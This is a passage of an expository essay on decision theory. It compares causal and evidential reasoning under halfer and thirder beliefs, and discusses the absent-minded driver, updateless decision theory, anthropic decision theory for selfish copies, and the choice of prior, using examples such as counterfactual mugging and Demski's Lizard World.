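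With $1,000,000 at stake, the difference hardly matters, since a CDT agent takes one box either way. But suppose the opaque box holds either $2,500 or nothing. Ex ante, one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $2,500 = $1,875 and two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $2,500 + $1,000 = $1,625, so one-boxing is ahead by $250. A CDT agent facing the boxes calculates the advantage of one-boxing as

- with thirding: 1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = +$167
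- with halfing: 1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125

The thirder takes one box, in line with the best policy, and the halfer takes both.

It is easy to see why thirding works. Each time the predictor plays this game, there is one original and, on average, half a simulation. If they all take one box, the originals lose $1,000 a game and the simulations cause a gain of half of $2,500, which makes $250 in total. Thirding weights the two kinds of agent in exactly these proportions, so the thirder's $167 is just the $250 divided by the average of 1.5 agents per game. The halfer gives the original three times the weight of the simulation when there are only twice as many originals, and so goes wrong whenever the prize is between $2,000 and $3,000. (The thirder's simulated copy also has to care more here than it did before. It must value the original's dollar at more than 80 cents of its own.)

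An EDT agent needs the opposite belief. It treats its choice as evidence of what all its copies do, so if the coin landed tails it expects one-boxing to go with both the gain of $2,500 and the loss of $1,000. Under halfing this comes to 0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,500 = $250, which is the ex ante figure. Under thirding, the agent gives extra weight to tails because there are two copies, and then counts the effects of both copies as well. The advantage of one-boxing according to each combination is:

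| | Halfing | Thirding |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | −$125 | +$167 |
| EDT | +$250 | +$667 |

The inflated figure in the last cell is harmless here, but if the prize were $1,800, an EDT thirder would still take one box, even though two-boxing would be better by $100 ex ante. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) therefore studies the two matched pairs, EDT with a form of halfing and CDT with thirding, as alternatives to ex ante optimality.

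Betting losses alone don't settle the dispute, because they depend on Beauty's decision theory as well as her beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, give a bet that can be adapted to her case. At every waking she may accept a bet that pays her $1.10 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. A CDT halfer, who considers each waking separately, accepts and loses 45 cents on average, because she loses twice after tails. An EDT halfer notices that if she accepts now she will accept at the other waking too, so she declines. The bet therefore counts against combining halfing with CDT, and someone already confident of halfing could equally take it as an argument against CDT.

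Another difficulty is that a CDT halfer would need to know how the predictor makes her mistakes, even where this makes no difference to how often she is right. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin first, she always simulates the agent and then does the opposite of what the simulation indicates a quarter of the time. She is still right 75% of the time, and the best policy is unchanged. But there are now always two agents, so halfers and thirders both give probability 1/2 to being the simulation, whose choice shifts the chance of a full box by 50 percentage points. One-boxing is ahead by 0.5 × 0.5 × $2,500 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $125, so the halfer now takes one box, as a CDT thirder does in both versions.

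### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's main example, which involves no predictor, a man in a bar is planning his drive home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night at a motel, worth 1. He can't tell the two exits apart, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

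If he cannot randomise, the best he can do is always continue, for a payoff of 1. If he continues with probability p at each intersection, the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

which is highest at p = 2/3, where it is worth 4/3.

Now he reaches an intersection. Over many trips he would pass the first intersection every time and the second two thirds of the time, so by thirding he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Suppose he uses this to reconsider his plan, and asks what probability q of continuing would be best from here on. The value is

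3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

which is highest at q = 1/3. He now wants to leave the highway twice as often as he had planned, although he knew all along that he would reach an intersection and his preferences have not changed. Piccione and Rubinstein calculate that the only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9. That plan is worth about 1.19, less than the 1.33 he could have had.

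The driver's reasoning resembles the EDT thirder's. He counts the new plan's effects at both intersections when he imagines being at the first, then counts its effects at the second again when he imagines being there.

Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who, like a CDT agent, treats only his present choice as open and assumes he will follow the original plan at any other intersection. If he exits now, he gets 0 with probability 3/5 and 4 with probability 2/5, or 1.6 on average. If he continues from the first intersection, he will exit at the second a third of the time and get 4, and otherwise get 1, for an average of 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. Continuing is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 1.6, so he is indifferent and has no reason to depart from the plan of continuing two thirds of the time. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that this holds for every problem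 of this kind with a finite number of moves: a plan that is optimal ex ante is compatible with CDT and generalised thirding. The result fails with halfing, because the driver would give probability 2/3 to the first intersection and would strictly prefer to continue.

They do not claim that this settles the matter, and say that both ways of reasoning at the intersection have some appeal. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They accept that the driver must consider different things when he plans and when he acts, but find no inconsistency between the two. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that the model is at fault because it lets one undivided decision occur twice on the same route.

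### Compatible policies that are not optimal

"Compatible" here means that an agent who expects to follow the policy has no reason to deviate from it in any single choice. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable. Several policies can be ratifiable, and some of them may be bad.

Suppose the first exit is now worth 1 to the driver, the second 0, and driving past both 2. He should keep going at both intersections. But if he expects always to exit, he is sure he is at the first intersection, since he would never reach the second. If he continued, he would expect to exit at the second and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1. His beliefs about where he is and what his action would cause are correct. A third policy, continuing with probability 1/4 at each intersection, also passes the test, because it leaves him indifferent between exiting and continuing. It is worth 0.875, less than any other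 policy.

In general, the test only detects whether a small change of policy would be an improvement. The best policy passes, but so can a policy at a lower peak on the graph of ex ante value against the probability of continuing, or at the bottom of a valley where the slope is zero. Jessica Taylor, in the 2016 forum post *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*, describes passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for being the policy that UDT would choose. (SIA is the self-indication assumption.) Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend Piccione and Rubinstein's approach to games with several players and prove that every finite game has at least one solution of this kind, though there may be others.

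None of this affects the unreliable predictor with the $2,500 box. The graph there is a straight line that rises by $250 as the probability of one-boxing goes from 0 to 1, so a CDT thirder can settle only on one-boxing with probability 1. The driver could rank the compatible policies by their ex ante value and follow the best. But he would then be choosing his policy in the updateless way, and his beliefs about where he is would only confirm that CDT permits it.

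### Which predictors can be replaced by simulations

Piccione and Rubinstein's theorem covers exact copies, which always follow the same policy as the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask how far the theorem extends. They use a dependence function F to describe a predictor, a twin or anything else that depends on the agent. If the agent takes an action with probability p, F(p) is the probability that the predictor, twin or other dependent system takes the corresponding action. F(p) is p for an exact copy and 0.25 + 0.5p for the 75% predictor.

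Their harder example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora has to decide twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if she alone defects and 0 if she alone cooperates. She believes that Theodora thinks much as she does but is more indecisive, so that if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each occasion with probability

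F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is exactly what would happen if Theodora ran three independent simulations of Dorothea each time, then with probability 5/6 did what most of them did and with probability 1/6 did the opposite. There would be six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by thirding Dorothea gives probability 1/7 to being the real one. CDT with these beliefs is compatible with the ex ante best policy, which is to cooperate about 88% of the time, for an expected payoff of about 2.19. It is also compatible with always defecting, which is worth 2.08, and with cooperating about 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy available to her.

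A simulation model of this sort exists when F can be written as a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions with no negative coefficients. The reason is that a predictor who runs N simulations sees only N actions, and the probability of any sequence of actions is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. This rules out some simple predictors. Suppose a predictor always fills the box for an agent that decides by a fair coin toss, but never for an agent that is certain to take one box or certain to take both. If she ran ten simulations of the coin-tosser, all ten would take both boxes about one time in a thousand. She could not then distinguish it from an agent that always takes both, so she would fill the box too seldom for the coin-tosser or too often for the other agent.

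If F is merely continuous, a predictor can still approximate it by running many simulations and acting on the fraction that cooperated. Cooper and colleagues show that as the number of simulations grows, the best policies for the approximate problem approach the best policies for the real one. However, the agent then has to believe in more and more simulations, even though none of them need exist.

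They then give a rule that needs no simulations, which they call generalised generalised thirding. A CDT agent only considers small departures from the policy it expects to follow, so its beliefs need only capture how F responds to small changes. Let a be 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. If the agent shifts its policy slightly towards a, by a fraction ε, then

F(p + ε(a − p)) ≈ F(p) + ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F(p))

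Here ρ is a weight, and τ(a) is the probability that the other party cooperates if the agent "is" that party and chooses a. The agent's credence in being the other party is proportional to ρ times the expected number of occasions on which that party acts. Suitable values of ρ and τ exist whenever F is differentiable (its graph has a definite slope at every point). The theorem is that, with these beliefs, a policy is compatible with CDT exactly when no small shift towards any action would raise its ex ante value. Every ex ante optimal policy meets this condition and is therefore compatible with CDT.

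In a second version of the twins' problem, F contains a square root, √(0.8p + 0.1), so no finite number of simulations will reproduce it. Dorothea has also taken medication that makes her choose at random a fifth of the time. Cooper and colleagues give Dorothea a weight of 0.8 and Theodora a weight of 2 for each of her two decisions, so Dorothea's credence that she is Dorothea is 0.8/4.8, or one sixth. If she is Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises by 0.2 the chance that both of Theodora's decisions are to cooperate, which is worth 0.6. The expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, which agrees with the best policy, always cooperating.

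The weights are not unique, though. For the 75% predictor with the $2,500 box, a weight of 1 gives the agent a credence of 1/2 in being the prediction and an expected gain of $125 from one-boxing. A weight of 2 gives a credence of 2/3, a smaller effect on the box, and a gain of $83. One-boxing is better under both weights, and by the theorem they always select the same policies. But no fact about the predictor determines whether the agent should be 50% or 67% confident that it is the prediction. These numbers therefore look more like a way of writing the ex ante calculation in causal terms than like beliefs about where the agent is, comparable to Beauty's belief about which waking it is.

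### Where no such beliefs exist

The method can fail altogether if F has a jump. Cooper and colleagues imagine an agent that is given a bottle of wine. The day before, a predictor poisoned the wine if she foresaw any chance, however small, that the agent would drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to the agent, poisoned wine −100, and no wine 0. The best policy is never to drink, since the wine is poisoned for any agent with a positive probability of drinking it.

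Suppose the agent expects to follow this policy. If it is the original, the wine is safe, and it would gain by drinking. If it is the prediction, nothing it does matters, because the original will not drink, whatever is in the bottle. So as long as the agent gives any probability to being the original, it prefers to drink, and the best policy is not compatible with CDT. Cooper and colleagues prove that no way of assigning self-locating beliefs that meets two conditions avoids this conflict. The agent must give some probability to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and treat choosing an action as making that copy more likely to take it. It must also give no probability to situations that cannot arise under its policy.

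The example depends on a predictor who reacts to arbitrarily small probabilities. If she instead ran ten simulations and poisoned the wine if the agent drank in any of them, F would be continuous, and the best policy would be to drink about one time in 2,000. The agent would gain very little from this policy, but CDT and the ex ante calculation would agree again. However, a predictor who can read the agent's source code may see the exact probabilities without sampling.

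The results also require the agent and its copies to randomise independently. Suppose an agent may pay $1 to open one of two boxes. A predictor simulates the agent and puts $3 in whichever box the simulation did not open, or in a box chosen at random if the simulation opened neither. If the agent and the simulation toss independent coins, the agent should open a box at random, for an average profit of 50 cents. If their tosses always match, the agent loses $1 whenever it opens a box, so the best policy is to refuse. But CDT does not permit refusing. Whatever the agent expects the simulation to do, one of the boxes has at least an even chance of holding the $3, so if the agent is the original, it would rather open that box than refuse. If it is the simulation and expects the original to refuse, its choice makes no difference.

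A last problem is that agents can sometimes tell themselves apart. Cooper and colleagues mention twins in a prisoner's dilemma who wear shoes of different colours. Each can see which twin she is, so a CDT agent who believes her eyes will defect, however similar their reasoning. CDT would let her cooperate only if she gave some probability to being the twin with the other shoes. Cooper and colleagues allow this by leaving observations out of their basic model and letting the agent identify with anything whose policy depends on its own. An agent may be unable to tell at its creation whether it is the original. But if a CDT agent later sees something that no simulation would have contained, and believes what it sees, it will take both boxes again.

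## Preferences in place of self-locating probabilities

Unlike a CDT agent, a UDT agent doesn't need beliefs about which copy it is. It identifies with the decision procedure that all the copies run, so it can choose the policy whose overall results it prefers without assigning a probability to being the original or the simulation.

A forum post of 2014, *SUDT*, gives a simple formal version. It has a set of possible worlds w, a prior P over those worlds, and a utility function u. If every copy follows policy π in world w, the outcome is o(w, π), and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value of

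Σ P(w) × u(o(w, π))

The copies appear only inside o, as part of what happens in the world. Nothing the agent observes changes P.

In an example the post takes from Yudkowsky, Omega makes a million copies of an agent and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, every copy wakes in a green room, and if it lands tails, one copy wakes in a green room and the rest in red rooms. Omega then asks the copies in green rooms how the coin landed, and humanity survives only if they answer correctly.

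A copy that wakes in a green room and updates will be about 1,000 to 1 confident of heads, since its chance of waking in a green room was 100% on heads and one in a million on tails. Halfers and thirders agree on this because there are a million copies either way. If the copy also assumes that the others will answer as it does, it will say heads, and humanity will survive one time in 1,000. The policy of saying tails saves humanity 999 times in 1,000, so the updateless agent says tails.

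One commenter denied that updating leads to the wrong answer, arguing that a copy should count only its own share of the decision. That share is the whole decision on tails and one millionth of it on heads. Weighting the two cases by these shares restores the prior odds of 999 to 1 in favour of tails. The updateless agent reaches the same answer without updating or dividing the decision into shares.

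### Not updating on one's own existence

An agent's own existence is among the observations that it ignores when it compares policies. This sounds reckless, but in ordinary bets it makes no difference. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin, creates one agent on tails and creates nobody on heads. It then offers the agent a ticket that costs x and pays £1 if the coin landed tails. The agent's prior for tails is only 1/2, so one might expect it to pay no more than 50p. But the policy of buying is worth

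1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × 0

because on heads there is nobody to buy the ticket. This is positive at any price below £1, so the agent bets exactly like one that has updated on its existence and is certain of tails.

The two agents differ only when a policy affects worlds that do not contain the agent, or affects which worlds do contain it, as with the god who creates only people he expects to take one box. In these cases, the updateless agent gives weight to results it will never see. *SUDT* defends this by treating the agent as a program, which has an output for every input, including inputs it never receives. Omega can respond to the output without running the program, so the choices of a version of the agent that never has any experiences can still affect the real world. But an agent that is certain it has experiences may still ask why it should care about those effects.

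### A ticket for one agent or two

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Stuart Armstrong (2011) applies the updateless method to the dispute between halfers and thirders. In one of his examples, a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one agent on heads and two on tails, in identical rooms. A halfer in one of the rooms gives tails a probability of 1/2, and a thirder gives it 2/3. The machine offers every agent a ticket that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. How much should an agent be willing to pay for it?

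The agents are identical and know it, so at any price x either all of them will buy or none will. If they care about the total that they win between them, buying is worth

1/2 × 2(1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1 − 3x/2

and they should pay up to two thirds of a pound. If they care about the average amount per agent, buying is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

and they should pay up to 50p. So agents who value the total bet like thirders and agents who value the average bet like halfers, although they all give the coin an even chance throughout. What looked like a disagreement about probability is now a disagreement about values. An agent devoted to some cause outside itself, such as making paperclips, will also pay up to two thirds of a pound, because on tails the cause gains twice.

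Nobody existed before the toss to make this plan, so Armstrong needs a reason for the agents to follow it. He starts from the principle that an agent can commit itself to a future decision if its later self remembers the commitment and has the same preferences. This is enough for Sleeping Beauty, who can plan on Sunday before the experiment starts. To cover agents newly created by the machine, Armstrong adds that a problem's history is irrelevant, so the decisions should be the same whenever the agents, choices, consequences and probabilities are the same. He imagines that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday, and that somebody offers to sell her those memories back only while she makes her decision. She seems to have no reason to buy them. The new agents should therefore judge their policy from a hypothetical time 0, as if an earlier self had planned for them all.

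Armstrong's anthropic decision theory extends the method to agents who are not exact copies. ("Anthropic" refers to reasoning about one's own existence or location.) He defines a linking as a restriction on the decisions that two agents might jointly make, such as "we will both decide alike". A linking is self-confirming if agents who both believe it will make it true. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking and the prior probabilities of the worlds.

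For example, each ticket-buyer might have an independent 50% chance of liking the ticket's colour, which would make the ticket worth 5p more to them. If the buyers serve a common cause, they can safely assume that they will all decide alike at any price below 66.7p or above 71.7p. At prices in between, the assumption could be false, because buyers who made it might buy only if they liked the colour. When several linkings are possible and each agent prefers a different one, Armstrong regards the choice between them as a problem of negotiation, which he leaves open.

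### Where the preferences come from

An agent that values the average has to decide whom to average over. If it also counts Ω bystanders who have no tickets, the most it will pay is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) pounds. This is 50p with no bystanders, 57p with one and 65p with ten, and it approaches the thirder's price as Ω grows. Armstrong points out that halfers have the same difficulty. Their probabilities depend on the "reference class", the set of observers from which they imagine they were drawn at random, and there is no obvious way to choose it.

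Preferences can also make an agent bet as if it held a belief that it doesn't hold. According to the doomsday argument, humanity will probably die out soon, because otherwise people alive today would be surprisingly early among all the humans who will ever live. In Armstrong's version, an average utilitarian chooses between a ticket that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 on an unrelated event of the same probability. Suppose that probability is one half and that survival would multiply the number of people who ever live by ten. A pound adds only a tenth as much to average wellbeing if humanity survives, so the unrelated ticket is worth five and a half times as much to him. He therefore bets as if he expected humanity to die out soon, even though he gives survival a probability of one half.

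Wei Dai devised UDT partly to deal with these puzzles, but in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* he worries that turning them into questions of preference merely sidesteps them. If how an agent treats its copies depends on its preferences, he asks, where are those preferences supposed to come from? In the comments, he adds that the problem remains unsolved until somebody shows either which preferences are right or that there is no right answer. He also doubts that exchanging these puzzles for ethical problems is a good move, because philosophers do not have a great record of solving ethical problems.

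One commenter saw nothing philosophically wrong with this and suggested that a law dictating how to value one's copies would only be a convenience. Armstrong gives a reason to doubt that these preferences replace any fact about probability. If the machine ran many times and every agent guessed tails, the guess would be right in half of the runs, but two thirds of the agents would be right. One can score the guesses by run or by agent, and no further evidence would show which score an agent ought to care about.

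This argument seems strong against anyone who hopes to settle the dispute by experiment. But it does not help an agent whose preferences don't cover the question, and most people's probably don't. Hardly anyone has had to decide whether two copies of herself each winning a pound is twice as good as one copy winning a pound. The designer of a UDT agent has to write some answer into its utility function, even if only by accident.

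### Agents that care only about themselves

So far, all the copies have wanted the same thing, but selfish copies want different things. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists in different places who both believe in "my country, right or wrong". They would describe their preferences in identical words, but each means a different country. Preferences that refer to "me", "here" or "now" rather than to how the world is are called indexical.

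It is unclear which bets a selfish agent should accept. In Armstrong's example, the two possible agents are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. If a coin lands heads, only one of them exists, and each is equally likely to be the one. If it lands tails, both exist, and Beauty values her own winnings but not Snow White's. Her view of the world where the coin landed heads and only Snow White exists depends on what she identifies with. If she identifies with her own body, she is indifferent to what happens there. If she identifies with anyone who has her psychology, she treats Snow White's loss as her own.

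| World | Probability | Beauty's payoff, bodily view | Beauty's payoff, psychological view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price she should pay | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

So the disagreement between halfers and thirders returns even among egoists. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable concept, and that agents that can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

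A deal between two copies shows one source of the instability. Copy 1 can accept a deal that gives it $10 and costs copy 2 $20. A selfish agent that does not yet know which copy it is expects to lose by this deal, since 0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $20 = −$5, so it would pay up to $5 to commit itself to refusing. If it then learns that it is copy 1, it wants the deal and would pay up to $10 to get out of the commitment. It has learned nothing new about the deal's effects, because it always knew that copy 1 would gain and copy 2 would lose.

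Dai calls indexical values "not reflectively consistent", meaning that an agent with such values would want to change them on reflection. He says UDT avoids the problem only because its utility function cannot represent such values. In the formula from *SUDT*, u assigns a number to a complete outcome, which can include the fact that copy 1 is $10 richer but not the fact that copy 1 is me. A UDT agent may care more about copy 1 than about copy 2, but then it must do so whichever copy it turns out to be. If it cares equally about both, it refuses the deal before and after learning its number. If it cares more than twice as much about copy 1, it favours the deal throughout, even when it is copy 2 and will have to pay.

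A commenter under *SUDT* tried to fit selfishness into the formula by describing an agent that cares how things go in its own world but is indifferent to worlds it does not inhabit. Once this agent knows how Omega's coin fell, it gives no weight to the other result and refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging. The post's author conceded that one can often reproduce updating this way, by assigning the same constant utility to every world that the observations rule out. But if the agent's decision determines whether it exists, the choice depends on the size of the constant, which has no counterpart in ordinary updating. The author found it odd that a number introduced only to imitate updating should settle such a choice.

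### Freezing or rewinding

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai considers three ways to build a selfish agent:

- Its utility depends on its own perceptions, as with AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises the reward it receives.
- Its utility depends on the world and never changes, and its designer includes a detailed description of the agent in the utility function at its creation.
- It starts out caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

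The agent that narrows its concern as it learns behaves like the one offered the $10. At first it cares about both copies and opposes the deal, but when it sees that it is copy 1, it stops caring about copy 2 and changes its mind. Dai considers this agent and the perception-based one reflectively inconsistent, and notes that both refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. The agent with a built-in description is consistent, but it is a poor model of people, who are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves.

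One commenter replied that an agent can point to itself without any description, much as an address in a computer file refers to whatever that computer stores at the address. Human selfishness may work this way, but that does not make it stable, because if somebody copies the agent, the same pointer will refer to a different person in each copy.

An agent whose concern had narrowed could prevent further narrowing by freezing its current values, which would turn it into an agent with a fixed description of itself. Dai thinks an AI that judged by its current values would do this. A human might instead decide that changing her values in response to observations had been a mistake, and rewind them to what they were before. If she rewound them to the time before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish. Dai does not know whether she should freeze her values, rewind them, or keep them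 even though they are inconsistent.

### Committing to care about one's copies

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, answered Dai in the comments on his 2023 post. In her theory, even agents that care only about their own observations value coexisting copies of themselves equally. She does not see this as a defect. She thinks it is always sensible to commit in advance to caring about one's copies, and irrational not to.

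Kosoy compares selfishness between copies with hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but $100 today to $110 tomorrow. The person's earlier and later selves disagree about whether the extra $10 is worth another day's wait. Kosoy accepts that this may describe human psychology accurately, but thinks a rational agent would settle such disagreements by negotiating with itself until its values were coherent. Dai replied that he still considered most of the problems on his list wide open.

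For an agent that does not know which copy it is, Kosoy's advice is good. If it gives probability p to being copy 1, the deal is worth

10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

dollars to it, so it should commit to refusing as long as p is below two thirds. Above that, it has no selfish reason to refuse, even though the deal still costs the two copies $10 between them. An agent whose creator has written "you are copy 1" into its memory has a p of 1 from the start. The deal is worth $10 to it, and a commitment to care equally about copy 2 would cost it that $10 and gain it nothing. "Always" is therefore too strong.

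The comparison with impatience does not help here either. Someone who takes the $100 today will still be around tomorrow to regret it, so she has her own reasons to avoid conflict with her later self. Copy 1 doesn't have those reasons to avoid conflict with copy 2, because it will never be copy 2.

Negotiation might still work if each copy had something to offer. Suppose copy 2 can accept the same deal in reverse, gaining $10 at a cost of $20 to copy 1. Each copy then loses $10 if both accept and nothing if both refuse. This is the twin prisoner's dilemma again, so copies that follow EDT or FDT will refuse even if they are selfish and know their numbers. But in the original deal copy 2 has no decision to make, so it has nothing to trade.

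Armstrong's theory does not fill the gap. His principle about commitments does not cover selfish copies, because their preferences differ. For selfish agents he relies on a further principle, that agents should decide the same way in any two situations with the same linked decisions and payoffs. He suggests thinking of this as a bargain that every selfish agent would want everyone to adopt. But an agent that already knows it is copy 1 has no reason to want a bargain that makes it refuse the $10.

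Another commenter on Dai's 2023 post proposed that the agent make its commitment before it knows anything about itself. The agent has just woken up and has not yet looked at the world or at its own utility function, which is in a sealed envelope in front of it. It could then commit to cooperating with every other agent that is ever in the same position. Each would probably do better on average, and the commitment would stop an agent from later killing another in its sleep to steal five dollars. But to prefer this commitment, the agent has to average over the utility functions that might be in the envelope, which requires a common scale for what different agents want. The proposal also works only if the agent's creator has left the envelope sealed.

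Without such a moment, the agent could reach impartiality only by judging its policy from a standpoint at which it might have been either copy. A UDT agent does this if its utility function gives both copies equal weight, but copy 1 was never in that position and has no selfish reason to adopt it now. Copy 1 can still make its values stable from now on. If it expects to be copied tomorrow, it will commit today to treating the two new copies alike, because it may wake up as either. Copies 1 and 2 will make no such commitment to each other. Like Son of CDT, each agent then has a cut-off at its creation. It cooperates fully with copies that branch off later and treats the one that was already separate as a stranger.

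## Which prior the agent should use, and whether it can still learn

Even an agent that cares equally about all its copies needs probabilities for the worlds those copies might live in. In the examples so far, the problem statement included them, such as a fair coin or a predictor that was right 99% of the time. An agent that judges policies from the standpoint of its creation has to get its probabilities from somewhere else, and if it is updateless, it will keep using them whatever it later learns.

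The choice of prior matters most in cases like counterfactual mugging. In some other problems, as the forum post *Two Types of Updatelessness* points out, an agent does better even by its present beliefs if it decides from an earlier point of view. But paying Omega is no better by the agent's present beliefs, because the benefit goes to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes exist. Whether paying has the higher expected value therefore depends entirely on the prior.

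### Credences at creation and before any evidence

The obvious candidate for the prior is the set of credences the agent actually had at its creation. Their advantage is that the agent held them and could have used them to rewrite itself, so they lead to a policy it had both a reason and an opportunity to adopt.

But they depend on accidents of timing. Suppose Omega tosses its coin on Monday and gets tails. An engineer builds one agent on Sunday and another of the same design on Tuesday, with the result already in its memory. By Wednesday, when Omega asks each of them for $100, they have the same evidence about the coin and want the same things. The Sunday agent gave heads a probability of one half at its creation, so it pays. The Tuesday agent gave heads a probability of zero, which makes the policy of paying worth −$100, so it refuses. If the engineer mistakenly built an agent that started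 out 99.5% sure of tails, it would also refuse, because paying is worthwhile only if heads starts with a probability of about 1% or more.

Philosophers use the term "ur-prior" for a hypothetical set of probabilities that contains no evidence. An agent's credences at any time should then be the ur-prior conditioned on everything it has learned by then. (Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory also judges policies from initial credences.) The Sunday and Tuesday agents can share an ur-prior, since it leaves out both the result of the toss and the engineer's record of it. If that ur-prior gives heads a probability of one half and treats Omega's offer as given, both agents pay.

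However, no agent ever held these probabilities or had the chance to commit itself based on them. It is also unclear what they should be. An ur-prior has to leave out any evidence about Omega as well as about the coin, and it is hard to say how probable an honest predictor who hands out money would seem to somebody with no evidence about anything. A machine can't avoid the question by learning the right prior from people because, as Vanessa Kosoy remarks in the comments on *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, it would need some ur-prior to learn theirs.

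Textbook treatments avoid the question by using a prior that includes Omega's honesty but not the result of the toss. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Abram Demski (2024) points out that the reader has to construct this prior from a description in which the coin has already landed tails. Demski considers how to do this in general an extremely important question, and says it is one way to state the essay's main point.

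### Solomonoff's prior

The best-known attempt to write down a prior for an agent with no evidence comes from Ray Solomonoff, who developed it in the 1960s. It treats each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out everything the agent will observe, and gives a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L). The probability of observing a sequence x is then

M(x) = Σ 2^(−L(p))

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so simple worlds start out ahead, but every world that a computer could simulate gets some weight. An updateful agent with this prior would in time make good predictions in any of them. It would not start out knowing how Omega's coin fell, because a program needs about one extra bit to specify heads and about one to specify tails.

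No computer can calculate M exactly, since there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever print x. M also depends on the programming language. Kosoy accepts this and expects there to be a right family of priors, whose members differ from each other by at most a constant factor, but no single correct prior within it.

A constant factor in the prior matters little to an updateful agent, because observations can offset it. If changing the language makes a hypothesis ten bits longer, its weight falls by a factor of 1,024, but ten observations that are each twice as likely under that hypothesis as under its rival will cancel the change. An updateless agent does not use later observations to correct its weights, so it will apply the factor of 1,024 for as long as it exists whenever its policy trades a gain in one world for a loss in another.

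A prior this broad also contains predictors who reward refusing. The forum post *Does UDT really get counter-factually mugged?* points out that if the agent updates on neither the coin flip nor meeting Omega, all that matters is which policy its original prior favours. This depends on how much weight the prior gives to muggers, to anti-muggers such as No-mega, and to anything else that might respond to the agent's policy. The post expresses doubt that anyone knows enough to work out what UDT would recommend for a given prior, and therefore that UDT is useful.

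One commenter under the post thought that an agent with a universal prior would pay because muggers are more likely to exist than anti-muggers. Another replied that a thought experiment tests one feature of a theory, so if the universal prior turned out to favour anti-muggers, one should change the thought experiment to exclude them. This is a fair defence of counterfactual mugging as a test, but it doesn't help an agent whose prior favours anti-muggers, because nobody will exclude them for it.

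### Lizard World

Demski gives an example that puts numbers on the difficulty. Before an agent has observed anything, it gives a probability of one half to living on Earth and one half to living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they give a large reward R to any agent whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. (They make an exception for their own offer, since an agent on Earth that tried to earn the reward would be behaving updatelessly.)

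Suppose the agent will meet Omega if it lives on Earth. The policy of paying earns $4,950 on average there and nothing from the lizards, while the policy of refusing earns nothing on Earth and R in Lizard World. If ε is the prior probability of Lizard World, an updateless agent refuses when

ε × R > (1 − ε) × $4,950

This is true once R exceeds $4,950 if ε is one half, or about $4.95 billion if ε is one in a million.

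The agent can see that it is on Earth and that there are no lizards, so an updateful agent would dismiss the hypothesis. But the lizards' reward depends on what the agent's policy prescribes on Earth, so an updateless agent has to give the hypothesis the same weight it had at the start.

These thresholds also assume that the agent was always certain to meet Omega on Earth. If its prior gave the meeting a 1% chance, the policy of paying would be worth only $49.50 on Earth. With even odds between the two worlds, any reward above $49.50 would then make the agent refuse.

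A preference for simple hypotheses does not guarantee that ε × R is small. Under Solomonoff's prior, if the program for Lizard World is 20 bits longer than the program for Earth, it gets about a millionth of Earth's weight, but a few more bits can describe an enormously larger reward. A limit on utility would keep ε × R small. If no outcome could be worth more than $1 million to the agent, a Lizard World with a probability of one in a million could add at most $1 to the value of refusing.

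A commenter under Demski's essay objected that there should also be anti-lizards, who punish whatever the lizards reward, and that the agent's behaviour changes only if one kind outweighs the other. Demski admitted to overstating the problem but did not expect everything to cancel. This seems right, because if the anti-lizards' program is one bit longer than the lizards', the anti-lizards offset only half the effect. In the one-in-a-million case, this would raise the threshold to about $9.9 billion and leave the problem otherwise unchanged.

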